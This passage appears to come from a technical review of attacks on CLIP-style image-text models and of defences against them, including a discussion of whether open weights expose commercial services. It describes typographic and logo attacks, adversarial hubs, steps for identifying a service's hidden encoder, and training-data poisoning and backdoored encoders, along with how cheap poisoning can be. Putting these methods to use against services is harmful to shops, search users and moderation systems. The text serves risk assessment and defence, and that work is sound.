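| ViT-B/16 | CommonPool, unfiltered | 98.0% | 88.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | CommonPool, filtered with CLIP | 98.5% | 71.2% |
| ViT-B/16, SigLIP | WebLI | 99.2% | 81.4% |
| ViT-L/16, SigLIP | WebLI | 99.6% | 86.5% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so several of OpenAI's models did worse than chance. The average loss of 26 points probably understates the effect on models that a service would use. It includes 13 weakly trained models whose accuracy changed by less than two points, presumably because they had hardly learned to recognize written words. Without them, the average loss is about 30 points.

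The number of parameters made no clear difference, but the training data did. Filtering CommonPool, a collection of image-text pairs from the web, to keep only the pairs that OpenAI's CLIP scored highly lowered the resulting model's accuracy on the photographs with words by 17.5 points. This fits the idea that filtering with CLIP passes on CLIP's weakness. But unfiltered data is an unattractive alternative. Lin and colleagues report that a model trained on 1.28 billion unfiltered pairs reached only 45.9% on ImageNet, compared with 63.3% for OpenAI's CLIP. SigLIP models were highly accurate on the clean photographs and lost fairly little accuracy on those with words.

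Encoders that divide the image into smaller squares tended to do worse, perhaps because they can make out smaller letters. Larger notes also caused more errors. A model that is better at reading is not always easier to mislead. Lin and colleagues found that an OpenCLIP model trained on LAION-2B matched words on a blank background to their text more strongly than OpenAI's model did, but in SCAM, OpenAI's model of the same size was misled more often.

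The test favours the attacker in one respect, because the written word is always one of the two labels, and a real service may not have that label. But adding more labels to those two can't raise a model's accuracy, because the object's label would still have to score higher than the written word, as well as higher than every added label.

Typed words worked even better than handwriting. When Westerhoff and colleagues added the same words digitally, accuracy fell by an average of 36 points. An attacker who uploads an image file can add words this way instead of photographing a note.

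### Logos and near-misses

CLIP models associate labels with logos and graphics as well as words. In *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2025) extracted about 87,000 logos, graphics and pieces of text from a public set of captioned web images. They pasted these onto ten photographs per class, kept the artifacts that most often produced a chosen label, then searched for the best position. They excluded any text that exactly matched a label.

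Some results are easy to explain, such as brown logos making models more likely to choose "brown hair" and red-and-white designs making them more likely to choose "Japan". Misspellings such as "senors" for "senior" also worked, so a filter that looks only for label names would miss them.

An attempt counted as a success only if the model chose the target label and still recognised the picture when a blank patch covered the same area, which ruled out cases where the mark merely hid the object. Success rates reached about 90% for single marks and nearly 100% for some combinations of text and graphics. Text worked best, and graphics without text worked worst. Marks found with one model often worked on others, though less often on SigLIP.

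The highest rates warrant some caution because several tasks had very few labels ("smiling," for instance, has only one alternative). Searching for marks also requires more access than writing a word, because the attacker has to test the marks on the victim model or a surrogate.

### When it matters that people can see the word

An attacker who has the model can use pixel perturbations to override a written word. In *Pixels still beat text*, Fort put a sticker reading "BIRD" on a picture of a dog, and CLIP labelled it a bird. A targeted perturbation then changed the label to "frog". But for an attacker without a suitable surrogate, a written word may be more reliable than a perturbation that has to transfer. Written words also work on physical objects, as the sticky notes show.

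A note reading "iPod" on an apple won't fool a person who checks every image. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025) points out that repeating one word across many images makes an attack easier to notice than using a different word on each, and proposes choosing words to suit each image.

Many services don't have a person check each image. In automatic moderation, people may review only the images that the model flags, so a written word that prevents the flag also keeps reviewers from seeing the image. A robot may act on a label before anyone sees it, which is one reason *Not What You Asked For* (2026) studies typographic attacks on household robots.

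Product photographs are a harder case because many of them normally contain text, such as a brand name, a slogan or a "compatible with" notice, and any of it could affect the label the model assigns. In text-to-image search, a seller could print a popular search phrase on a photograph, which would presumably raise its similarity to that phrase. Unlike an adversarial hub, the image would gain little in unrelated searches. Whether this is an attack depends on the product, since a shopper who searches for "camping" may want a poster with that word on it but would not want a toaster with it.

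These experiments measure CLIP models in controlled tests, so none of their figures is a success rate for a live labelling or search service.

### Defences and what they do to legitimate text

Hufe and colleagues turn their finding about attention heads into a defence. They rank the heads by $T$ and switch them off one at a time, keeping each change only if it improves accuracy on images with misleading words. They stop before accuracy on ordinary images falls by a full percentage point. In a ViT-B, this stops 8 of the 144 heads from contributing to the class token.

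They compared the method with a simpler defence that detects and blurs text in each image. The table shows accuracy on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. Each photograph has a wrong label printed on it.

| OpenCLIP model | No defence | Heads switched off | Text blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 46.9% | 66.8% | 68.5% |
| ViT-L | 51.9% | 72.2% | 75.1% |
| ViT-H | 54.1% | 75.3% | 80.0% |
| ViT-G | 46.7% | 68.8% | 79.6% |
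| ViT-bigG | 61.9% | 78.6% | 80.8% |

Blurring did better on every model and changed accuracy on the original photographs by at most 0.3 points. But the words were in Times New Roman, Georgia and Arial, which text-detection software handles easily. Handwriting may be harder to detect, and the software can't find a logo without letters. Blurring also adds a step for every image, whereas switching off heads adds no work once the operator has chosen the heads and embedded the whole gallery again with the changed encoder.

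Both defences discard information that some services need. With the heads switched off, the ViT-L's accuracy at recognising printed words from a short list fell from 65.8% to 35.5%. Across the five models and two list lengths, accuracy fell by about 9 to 31 percentage points. Ordinary benchmarks hardly show this loss because few of their labels depend on reading.

Switching off attention heads makes the model worse at reading text in images, but this hardly matters for skin-lesion diagnosis. On one set of images, misleading words lowered a medical CLIP model's accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and switching off heads raised it back to 81.4%. The loss would matter much more to a shop that wants to find products by the names on their packaging.

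Defence-Prefix, an earlier method, adds a learned token to the text of each label and does not change the image encoder, so an operator could keep the stored gallery vectors. Hufe and colleagues compared it with switching off attention heads on a ViT-L. On one set of photographs with sticky notes, Defence-Prefix raised accuracy from 50.6% to 82.8%, while switching off heads reached only 60.6%. Switching off heads did better on two other sets.

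Removing text from the training images also reduces accuracy. Lin and colleagues trained a CLIP model on 107 million image-caption pairs whose images had no detectable text. It responded much less to written words, but its ImageNet accuracy was 52.6%, about 11 points below OpenAI's CLIP. Some of that gap may come from having only about a quarter as many training pairs. They also tested BLIP, another image-text model, on searches for photographs whose captions depend on visible text. It ranked the right image first 56.3% of the time after training on a random sample, but only 31.8% of the time after training on images without text.

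Liu and colleagues report that suppressing the text-reading heads improves performance under attack by up to 46.9% and lowers accuracy on ordinary images by at most 1%. Their adaptive version suppresses a head only when its output is unusually strong compared with its output on images without text. This spares images without writing, but a genuine brand name could trigger the suppression just as a misleading word does.

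Hufe and colleagues did not test attacks designed to get around their defence. They argue that such attacks aren't feasible because an attacker can't use gradients to optimise a written word. But Qraitem and colleagues found effective marks by trial and error, without gradients, and an attacker could search the same way for words, fonts or logos that still work on a defended model.

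## Do open-weight models expose commercial services?

Huang and colleagues conclude that attackers can use the many public CLIP encoders to build perturbations that threaten systems they have never seen. Applied to commercial services, the argument has four premises:

1. Commercial services use public CLIP models, descendants of them, or models trained much like them.
2. Attacks computed on public models carry over to the models these services use.
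3. The altered images still work after the service has resized and compressed them, picked out objects, and weighed text and other ranking signals.
4. Attackers gain more from public weights than they could from queries or written words alone.

If all four premises hold, publishing weights makes commercial services easier to attack. But the first two are hard to satisfy together, because "trained much like them" describes almost every model that can compare images with text, while attacks carry over reliably only between models that are much more closely related. The argument works only if both premises are true under the same meaning of "related".

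### What the providers disclose

Google discloses the most about its model. Choi and Duerig (2026), in *Gemini Embedding 2*, announced in March a model that embeds text, images, video, audio and documents. According to the technical report, also titled *Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026), training started from the parameters of Gemini, Google's general-purpose multimodal model. A single transformer processes every kind of input, and the model averages the transformer's outputs into one vector. Gemini Embedding 2 is therefore not a CLIP model, although Google trained it with a similar contrastive loss.

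Amazon released Nova Multimodal Embeddings in October 2025. According to its technical report, Amazon trained the model with a contrastive loss and next-token prediction, but the report gives neither the architecture nor the starting parameters. AWS's *Amazon Nova Multimodal Embeddings*, a description of the service for customers, says the model is a proprietary transformer. Developers train language models with next-token prediction, so its use here suggests that Nova descends partly from a language model, but its image encoder could still have started as a CLIP model. Amazon also reports that it tested Nova against attackers who alter inputs or indexed data, but it publishes no figures.

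Microsoft's Image Analysis service, which includes image embeddings, runs on the company's own Florence model, according to *Announcing general availability of Azure AI Vision Image Analysis 4.0 API* (Lu, 2023). Microsoft trained Florence on billions of text-image pairs. Microsoft will shut the service down on September 25, 2028, and its migration guide suggests two replacements for image embeddings. One is Embed, a commercial model from Cohere, which the guide describes only by its inputs and outputs. The other is SigLIP, so customers who follow the guide may move from Microsoft's own model to one that anyone can download.

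Pinecone lets customers choose their encoder. Its image-search demo runs on a public CLIP model, and its sample shopping application, described in Pinecone's *Multimodal search*, uses Google's embedding service.

Shopping sites vary in how much they disclose about their models. Taobao and JD disclosed nothing about theirs to Xu and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues, in their hubness study, name the furniture retailer Wayfair as a user of Google's embeddings. At least one large marketplace, Mercari in Japan, has said that it uses a model derived from a public one. *Improving Visual Recommendation on E-commerce Platforms Using Vision-Language Models* (Yada, Akiyama and colleagues, 2025) describes how Mercari fine-tuned SigLIP on a million of its own product images and titles to recommend similar-looking items. Smaller shops can get such a model ready-made. Marqo, which sells product search,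 has published one for fashion. According to the model's public description, which Xenova edited in *Add Transformers.js example code*, it was built from an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-2B.

Some commercial services certainly run public CLIP models or models derived from them, but nobody seems to know how many. Zhang and colleagues write, without citing a source, that a fairly small number of encoders dominate real deployments, so attackers can often guess the right architecture.

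The largest providers may be moving away from CLIP. Shanbhogue and colleagues describe a general shift from pairs of encoders to models built on multimodal language models. Better retrieval gives providers a commercial reason to switch. Gemini Embedding 2 ranked the correct COCO image first for 62.9% of captions, compared with 53.1% for Google's previous model. However, vectors from different encoders aren't comparable, so a service that switches has to embed its whole gallery again. Older encoders may therefore stay in use for years after better ones appear.

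### Finding out which encoder a service runs

An attacker may be able to identify a public encoder even if the service keeps its name secret. *Pre-trained Encoder Inference* relies on the fact that an attacker can compute an image that looks like noise but has almost the same embedding as, say, a photograph of a cat. This works only for the encoder used in the computation. Any other encoder gives the noise a different embedding. The attack has three steps:

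1. For each candidate encoder, compute several noise images that imitate ordinary photographs.
2. Submit the noise images and the photographs to the service.
3. Measure how closely the service's answer to each noise image matches its answer to the photograph it imitates.

If $\zeta_i$ is the average agreement for candidate *i*, the attack computes

$$
z_i=\frac{\zeta_i-\text{mean}(\zeta)}{\text{standard deviation}(\zeta)}
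$$

and names a candidate if it is the only one with a $z_i$ above 1.7.

*Pre-trained Encoder Inference* tested this with six candidates, including OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, on services the researchers built themselves. The attack found the right encoder for most of the services and never picked a wrong one. It used 50 noise images per candidate, so checking six candidates takes a little over 300 queries to the service. Computing the images is the expensive part if the attacker has to estimate gradients through a candidate's API. That takes about a million queries, at an estimated cost of no more than $100 per candidate. For an open-weight candidate, the attacker can calculate the gradients directly.

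The rule can miss good surrogates when two candidates both have high agreement scores, which could happen with ImageBind and the OpenCLIP model whose image encoder it contains. If one of six candidates agrees perfectly and the others not at all, its $z$ is 2.04. If two agree perfectly, each gets only 1.29, and the rule selects neither. An attacker would do better to look at the agreement scores themselves, since either model would be an excellent surrogate.

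Search results can also reveal which encoder a service uses. Garra, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *The TellTail of Embeddings*, tested this on 53 text-search models, 19 of which were on the attacker's list of candidates. The attacker sends 20 ordinary queries and collects every passage returned, then embeds those passages with each candidate and runs the same queries on them. The closest matches in the whole database must also be the closest in any smaller collection that contains them, so the right model reproduces every result list exactly.

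With ranked lists of two results each, this method was right about all 53 models, naming the model when it was among the candidates and otherwise recognising that it wasn't. With ten results, a single query was enough. Another version of the attack needs only the text that a chatbot writes after searching its documents. The attacker optimises queries to bring up an unrelated topic with one candidate model but not the others. After 190 queries, this version was right for 92.5% of the models. In OpenWebUI, a widely used chatbot application that rewrites queries before searching, it was right for 83.0%.

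The version with ordinary queries doesn't require the items to be text, so an attacker could download the pictures an image search returns and rank them with every public CLIP model for comparison. But Garra and colleagues tested no live third-party service, and there seems to be no published test on image search. The comparison could also easily miss a useful surrogate. Fine-tuning changes some rankings, so a fine-tuned SigLIP would probably look like an unknown model even if attacks computed on the original SigLIP still worked on it. A shop that moves sponsored or in-stock items up the list would distort the comparison too.

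Hiding the name of an unmodified public model offers little protection. If nobody outside the company can download the model, an attacker who identifies it still has no access to its gradients.

### How closely related the models have to be

The difference between close relatives and strangers is largest for adversarial hubs. On average, Zhang and colleagues' hubs came first for 76.5% of captions when one of the surrogates had the same image encoder as the victim, and for 0.15% otherwise. If $q$ is the chance that the attacker's surrogates include the service's encoder, the expected rate is

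$$
0.765\,q+0.0015\,(1-q)
$$

If the attacker guesses the encoder correctly for one service in ten, the expected success rate is about 7.8%, and about 98% of that comes from the services where the guess was right. Identifying the encoder first is valuable because the attacker then knows which services those are.

Hubs for a single topic follow the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues made such hubs on ImageBind and tested them on OpenCLIP, where word hubs ranked first for 26.1% of their target captions and cluster hubs ranked first for all of theirs. Hubs transferred much less well between other pairs of models. Similarly, perturbations aimed at a chosen text worked every time on a model with the same image encoder, but almost never on unrelated models or Amazon's Titan. The results for the hubs in Pinecone's demo fell in between, and the two models there were related but not closely.

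Untargeted attacks carry over much further. Huang and colleagues' universal perturbation carried over to nine other CLIP models. They also tried it on four chat models that combine a CLIP-type image encoder with a language model. It lowered the quality score of captions for COCO photographs by 64.1% for BLIP-2 and 53.3% for OpenFlamingo, but by less than 30% for LLaVA and MiniGPT-4.

Tests on chat models have become more relevant to search because Google now builds its embedding model from one. Attacks succeeded in some of these tests. For example, those that Zhao and colleagues prepared on CLIP models had the intended effect on recent chat models in most cases. Replacing a CLIP model with a multimodal language model therefore doesn't automatically make a service safe. But making a chat model describe the wrong subject is easier than making an image outrank thousands of others, and nobody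 appears to have published such an attack on Gemini Embedding 2 or Nova.

Both premises hold in two cases. Some services run a public CLIP model or a close descendant, and even demanding attacks transfer to these. Many others run more distant relatives, and the attacks that transfer to these mostly just make the model wrong. For attacks that aim for a chosen label or a high rank in many searches, the evidence on distant relatives is poor or missing, except for the tests on chat models and the image-search tests with "hen" as the target.

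### From the embedding to the results page

A perturbation has to survive whatever a service does to an image before embedding it. There is good evidence that perturbations in query images can survive this processing. Xu and colleagues' "hen" pattern worked more often than not on four live search engines, at least three of which seem to locate an object in the picture first.

Attackers can also prepare for compression. In their illusions study, Zhang and colleagues computed perturbations that account for JPEG compression, and these succeeded against it 88% and 94% of the time. Hubs were less robust in the hubness study, which tested a mixture of compression, blurring, colour changes, flips and changes of perspective. Even when the attacker had the model and prepared for these changes, the hub came first for only 24.6% of captions, compared with 85.1% without processing.

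Other ranking signals are a bigger problem for someone who plants an image in a gallery. On ImageBind, an average hub has a similarity of 0.39 to a caption, while the photograph that the caption describes has 0.31. Suppose a shop also compares the search phrase with each product's title and ranks products by

$$
(1-w)\,s_{\text{image}}+w\,s_{\text{title}}
$$

If the right product's title scores 0.7 and the planted product's title scores 0.2, the planted product loses its lead once $w$ exceeds about 14%. The title scores are invented, but the hub's lead of 0.08 is real, and other signals can easily outweigh a lead that small. However, sellers write their own titles. Although no title can match every search, one can easily match every search about camping, so a topic hub with a suitable title would keep its advantage.

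Many search systems also use a second model to reorder the best candidates. Garra and colleagues found that such a model hardly affected their attack on OpenWebUI. This is weak evidence about planted images, because their attack changes the query. In about 70% of cases, all 100 candidates were already about the attacker's topic, so reordering them could not bring up anything else. A planted image would be ranked against 99 others, many of them good matches.

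There is good evidence that altered images survive when used as search queries or sent to labelling services. Researchers don't seem to have planted one in a large shopping site's live gallery and measured how it ranked, so survival is largely untested for the attack that would do a marketplace the most harm.

### What public weights add to queries and written words

How much an attacker gains from public weights depends on the goal. An attacker who only wants to remove the correct label hardly needs them. DPAttack usually removed it on commercial labelling services with about 20 queries per image and no surrogate model.

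Open-weight models help moderately when an attacker wants the service to return a specific label. Starting from a transfer attack raised the success rate on Titan from 30% to 42%, and Xu and colleagues' CLIP-based pattern cut the average number of queries against one classifier by more than three-quarters. If nobody will look at the picture, adding written words to it is a viable alternative to both methods and takes no technical skill.

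Open weights can help an attacker most in planting a hub, but only if the surrogate model shares the victim's image encoder. With a shared encoder, the transfer attack beat the query attack by a wide margin; otherwise it did worse.

These comparisons leave out two advantages of working from public weights. The attacker does all the preparation offline, so the service has nothing unusual to detect until the finished image arrives. The attacker can also reuse a universal perturbation on many images, whereas a query attack needs new queries for each one. An attacker with thousands of pictures to alter might therefore prefer a transfer attack that works 20% of the time to a query attack that works 40% of the time.

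### If no weights were public

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes judging open models by their marginal risk, which is the risk they add to what people could already do with closed models and other existing technology. By this standard, assessing an attack that uses public weights requires comparing it with what the attacker would do without them.

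Withholding CLIP models would still leave commercial services exposed to many attacks. Query attacks, misleading words placed in images, and model extraction need no public weights, and attackers can also use public ImageNet classifiers as surrogates.

An attacker could even train a new CLIP model. In *CLIPA-v2*, Li, Wang and Xie (2023) trained one that reached 81.1% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet for less than $10,000 of computing. As long as large collections of captioned images are public, keeping weights secret would stop casual attackers but not a well-funded fraud operation. Secrecy could also only affect future models, because no one can recall those that people have already downloaded.

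People can still make a good case for worrying about open weights. Most attackers are casual, and published code and ready-made patterns let them use methods they couldn't have invented. Small shops are the most likely to run an unmodified public model and the least likely to have a security team. An attacker can easily identify such a model, prepare a hub offline and upload it as an ordinary product photograph. The attacker can also upload hundreds of images, so a low success rate may be enough.

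The best reply is that the most exposed services are those that chose to run public weights. If those weights had never been published, these services would have had to buy a closed model or go without. They accept some risk in return for a free model that they can inspect and modify, as they do with other free software. Their customers bear part of the risk and had no say in the choice, which is a reason to expect the services to take reasonable precautions. Restricting open weights would be justified if they endangered services that did not choose to use them, but the evidence for that is weaker. It consists mostly of untargeted attacks, loosely scored image-search results for one easy target, and attacks on chat models.

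That reply seems right for the services tested so far, though the 2026 results on chat models could weaken it. If someone showed that hubs computed on public models appear on the first page of results in a search built on Gemini Embedding 2 or Nova, the marginal risk from open-weight models would appear much higher.

Defenders would also lose a lot if weights were secret. Westerhoff and colleagues could compare 99 models because they could run them all. Hufe and colleagues examined the network's internals to find the attention heads that process text, and an operator needs access to the parameters to switch those heads off. Huang and colleagues published their perturbations as X-TransferBench, which operators can use to test their own models. Customers of an embedding API can run such tests too, but they can't repair the encoder if it fails.

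### Flaws that come with the weights

A service that uses a public encoder inherits its flaws. Some are accidents of training, such as CLIP's tendency to classify an image by the words written in it. An attacker may plant others before the service chooses its model, and would then need neither a surrogate model nor queries to the service to develop the attack.

An attacker can poison the training data. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, planted a backdoor, a flaw that stays inactive until an image contains a trigger, in this case a small patch. They pasted the patch onto varied photographs and gave each one a caption describing the same target. The patch was the only thing these images had in common, so contrastive training linked it to the target text. The backdoor required 300 poisoned images among three million, or 0.01%. Making the model mislabel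 one particular picture took only three poisoned images.

Getting the images into a training set can be cheap. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues calculated that they could have poisoned 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 images, for $60 (*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, 2023). LAION-400M is a list of web addresses and captions, so anyone who trains on it has to download the pictures. Some of the addresses are on expired domains, which an attacker can buy and use to put different pictures at the old addresses.

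This method leaves the captions unchanged, so the attacker has to choose a target that enough of them already mention. The makers of the list used CLIP to remove badly matched pairs, but only before the images were swapped. A developer who repeats the check after downloading would probably catch many of the swapped images.

Poisoning may also be easier than percentages suggest. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of very different sizes, even though the larger models trained on far more text. If CLIP models behave similarly, 300 images might be enough in a collection of two billion (0.000015% of the data), but this is a guess because the experiments were on text.

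A backdoor can also arise by accident. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) searched for image-caption pairs whose embeddings have unusually few close neighbours, as poisoned pairs typically do. In Conceptual Captions, a widely used set of about three million pairs, they found an unintentional backdoor that a popular OpenCLIP model had learned. They could check the whole set in 15 minutes on four GPUs.

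The other way is to alter a finished encoder and publish the result. *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2022) starts from a clean encoder $f$ and trains an altered copy $f'$. In simplified form, the training tries to maximise

$$
\sum_x\Big[\cos\big(f'(x\oplus e),\,f'(r)\big)+\lambda\,\cos\big(f'(x),\,f(x)\big)\Big]
$$

where $x\oplus e$ is an image with the trigger $e$ pasted on, $r$ is a reference picture of the attacker's target, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term moves every image with the trigger towards the target. The second keeps all other images where they were, so the altered encoder scores about as well as the original on ordinary benchmarks. The method worked on OpenAI's CLIP image encoder and doesn't need CLIP's training data.

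When a company builds a classifier on an altered encoder, the encoder's backdoor can carry over, even if the company's own training data is clean. But the attacker first has to persuade the company to download the altered copy. The company can prevent this by getting the model from its original developer and verifying the file. This doesn't help if the developer's training data was poisoned, because the developer's own copy then contains the flaw.

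Closed models can also have poisoned training data. AWS states that Nova's data may include open-source datasets and publicly available data, so someone who poisons a public collection might affect Amazon's customers. Huang, Erfani and colleagues could trace the accidental backdoor from the captions to the OpenCLIP model because both were public. Nova's customers, however, have to rely on Amazon to search its training data.

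## What defences take away from the attacker

An attacker with limited access needs a surrogate that responds to small changes in an image much as the service's model does, and a perturbation that still works after the service has processed the image. A query attack also needs answers that show whether each change helped, and some attacks need the service's list of labels. Most defences remove only one of these, so a defence that stops one attack may not affect another.

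### Encoders that respond less to small changes

An operator can retrain a public encoder so that small perturbations hardly change its embeddings. In this method, called adversarial fine-tuning, each training step computes perturbations that mislead the current encoder, then adjusts the encoder to resist them.

Two versions for CLIP are the usual points of comparison. TeCoA, which Chengzhi Mao and four colleagues published in 2023, uses labelled images and trains the encoder to match each altered image with the text of its correct label $y$:

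$$
\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ -\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)
$$

FARE, which Christian Schlarmann and three colleagues published in 2024, needs no labels. It keeps the altered image's embedding close to the one that the original encoder $f_0$ gives the unaltered image:

$$
\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \big\|f_\theta(x+\delta)-f_0(x)\big\|^2
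$$

In both formulas, $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the image encoder. FARE also keeps the embeddings of ordinary images close to the original ones, so it should preserve more of what CLIP has learned.

Xing and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with both methods on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs. They also tried PMG-AFT, a variant of TeCoA that uses the original CLIP as a guide. The table shows average accuracy on 16 other image collections when the attacker had the fine-tuned encoder's parameters.

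| Encoder | Original images | Attack at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.5% | 2.7% |
| TeCoA | 40.3% | 26.5% |
| PMG-AFT | 42.3% | 28.8% |
| FARE | 51.0% | 20.0% |

TeCoA lowers accuracy by 21 percentage points on ordinary images and raises it by 24 on altered ones. If all mistakes count equally, it improves overall accuracy only when at least 47% of the images are attacks. For FARE, the threshold is 38%. Few services face attack rates close to these, though a mistake chosen by an attacker may do much more harm than an ordinary one.

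The losses may be smaller with better training data, because fine-tuning on the same small photographs without any attack already lowered average accuracy to 55.8%. On pictures of food, accuracy fell from 83.9% to 64.9% with this fine-tuning and to 30.0% with TeCoA.

Robust encoders do better against transfer attacks. Huang and colleagues tested their universal perturbations on a TeCoA encoder and a FARE encoder, both trained against changes of up to 2/255. The table shows the share of zero-shot performance lost, next to the average for nine undefended encoders and the largest pool of surrogates.

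| Type of perturbation | Undefended | FARE | TeCoA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel value changes by at most 12/255 | 75.6% | 13.4% | 6.6% |
| Small sum of squared changes | 89.7% | 58.3% | 27.0% |
| Visible patch | 96.0% | 96.2% | 95.8% |

The top row is encouraging because the perturbation was six times as large as those in training. But the encoders had no protection against patches. They had been trained only on changes that were small at every pixel, whereas a patch can completely replace the pixels in one area. The middle row is harder to interpret. It concerns perturbations constrained by their L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squared changes, which lets some pixels change much more than others. Huang and colleagues discouraged large L2 norms but set no firm limit, so these perturbations may have worked partly because they were stronger.

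All these figures are relative to each encoder's own accuracy on unaltered images, so they leave out whatever accuracy the fine-tuning itself cost.

Xu and colleagues found a similar benefit for ordinary classifiers. They tried UnivIntruder on 13 CIFAR-10 models that used some form of adversarial training. The attack produced the chosen label on 15% to 30% of images, compared with an average of more than 96% on models without such training. However, the adversarially trained models correctly labelled only 56% to 64% of the altered images, and many images that didn't get the attacker's label got a different wrong one.

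Certified robustness would prove that no perturbation within a given budget can change the output by more than a stated amount. In their illusions study, Zhang and colleagues argue that no budget is right. They show one image that still looks the same after a change of more than 0.3 (about 77/255) and another that looks different after a smaller change. This is a weak objection to a guarantee for 16/255, which would cover most of the attacks described so far. A more serious difficulty is that CLIP's scores lie close together. In the dog and wolf example, turning the embedding by 4.5 degrees was enough to change the label, so a useful guarantee would have to be very tight.

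### Compression and purification

An operator can try to destroy the perturbation by processing each image before it reaches the encoder, without changing the encoder itself. JPEG compression rounds off fine detail that people hardly notice but that perturbations often depend on. When Zhang and colleagues compressed their illusions before ImageBind embedded them, the success rate fell from 100% to 5%. On AudioCLIP, it fell to 27%.

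They then computed new illusions designed to survive the compression. Rounding normally leaves the attacker without a useful gradient, because a tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded value, so they replaced the rounding with a smooth approximation during the attack. The new illusions succeeded on ImageBind 88% of the time after compression and 72% of the time without it.

Compression still made the attack weaker. After compression, the new illusions had an average similarity of 0.40 to the chosen text, whereas ordinary illusions made in the same number of steps had reached 0.77 without it. But 0.40 is still high enough for the attack to work, because a typical photograph has a similarity of only 0.29 to its own label.

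A service can also use such processing to detect altered images. It compares an image's embedding with those of slightly blurred, rotated or compressed copies, which should all be similar. Zhang and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.88 for ordinary photographs and 0.37 for simple illusions, which makes the illusions easy to detect. Illusions that resisted JPEG compression averaged 0.78, and their range overlapped with that of ordinary photographs. UnivIntruder's images also passed a test of this kind, although Xu and colleagues had not designed them to do so. They probably passed because the pattern was computed using random transformations.

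Purifiers make larger changes. DiffPure adds noise to the image, then uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove both the noise and the perturbation. TPAP takes a single gradient step that should cancel the perturbation. IG-Defense adjusts important neurons inside the classifier and leaves the image unchanged. Xu and colleagues tested all three against UnivIntruder on ImageNet. Each cell gives the rate without the defence, then with it.

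| Defence | Accuracy on original images | Altered images labelled "hen" | Altered images labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 71.1% → 64.8% | 79.1% → 18.7% | 5.8% → 27.4% |
| IG-Defense | 76.2% → 52.3% | 83.4% → 11.2% | 5.1% → 31.3% |
| TPAP | 69.8% → 32.4% | 70.6% → 0.6% | 7.5% → 5.2% |

TPAP looks like the best defence in the middle column and the worst in the other two. It almost eliminated the label "hen", but the classifier still mislabelled nearly all the altered images and most of the unaltered ones. In effect, it turned a targeted attack into an untargeted one. That would protect a shop against a seller who wants a product to appear under a particular label, but it would not help a filter for banned products, which fails whenever the correct label disappears.

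DiffPure lowered accuracy on ordinary images the least, by about six points, but it recovered the correct label for little more than a quarter of the altered images.

### Counterattacks with CLIP's own encoder

Xing and colleagues proposed a defence in 2025 that uses the attacker's method against the attack. They noticed that a little random noise moves the embedding of an altered image less than that of an ordinary photograph. They call this "false stability" and measure it with

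$$
\tau=\frac{\|f(x+n)-f(x)\|}{\|f(x)\|}
$$

where $x$ is the image as it arrives, $f$ is the image encoder and $n$ is random noise. Their explanation is that the attack has pushed the image along the few directions to which the encoder responds most strongly. Random noise spreads over all directions, so hardly any of it lies along those few.

The defence has three steps:

1. Add random noise of up to 4/255 and compute $\tau$.
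2. If $\tau$ is at least 0.2, treat the image as ordinary, keep the noise and stop.
3. Otherwise, use projected gradient descent to find a change $\eta$, also within 4/255, that moves the embedding as far as possible from where it started:

$$
\max_{\|\eta\|_\infty\le 4/255}\ \|f(x+\eta)-f(x)\|
$$

The method takes two gradient steps by default and blends the results, giving the later step more weight. It needs no labels or training, so it could in principle work for search as well as classification.

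Accuracy under attack at 1/255 rose from 2.7% to 39.2%, while accuracy on original images fell only from 61.5% to 59.8%. On these figures, the defence raises overall accuracy if more than about one image in 20 is an attack, a far lower share than adversarial fine-tuning requires. The loss was much larger on ImageNet, where accuracy on original images fell from 59.7% to 49.4%.

Defending against stronger attacks takes more steps. At an attack strength of 4/255, five steps raised accuracy on attacked images from 0.1% to 20.6%, but accuracy on original images fell to 56.0%. Because too many steps can damage the image, Xing and colleagues recommend no more than three when the operator doesn't know how strong an attack will be.

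Combining the counterattack with FARE raised accuracy under attack at 1/255 from 20.0% to 33.9%, which is less than the counterattack achieved on the original CLIP. Adversarial fine-tuning makes the encoder less sensitive to pixel changes, and the counterattack depends on that sensitivity.

A simpler method did almost as well against the weaker attack. It flips and crops the image to make nine versions and combines their predictions. Accuracy under this attack was 33.3%, though it varied by about four points between runs, and accuracy on original images did not fall. Against the stronger attack, at 4/255, accuracy was only 7.8%.

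Later work tries to give the counterattack a better direction. *ATAC* (2025) argues that moving away from the attack does not necessarily bring the embedding closer to the right answer, and instead builds its correction from transformed copies of the image. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) explores more varied directions and reports average gains over earlier methods of 7.6% and 4.1% against two stronger attacks. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) uses several views of the image as a guide. In *FPT-Noise* (2025), accuracy under attack at 1/255 rose by 52.4 points, while accuracy on original images fell by 1.1 points.

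*Backdoor as Probe* (2026) compares eight such defences, including its own. The table shows accuracy for some of them, first on original images and then under attack. R-TPT adjusts the label texts separately for each image.

| Defence | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.1% / 0.6% | 65.0% / 0.1% |
| Counterattack of Xing and colleagues | 54.7% / 35.8% | 71.0% / 7.0% |
| R-TPT | 71.2% / 60.0% | 65.7% / 58.3% |
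| *Backdoor as Probe* | 65.9% / 60.7% | 62.3% / 28.6% |

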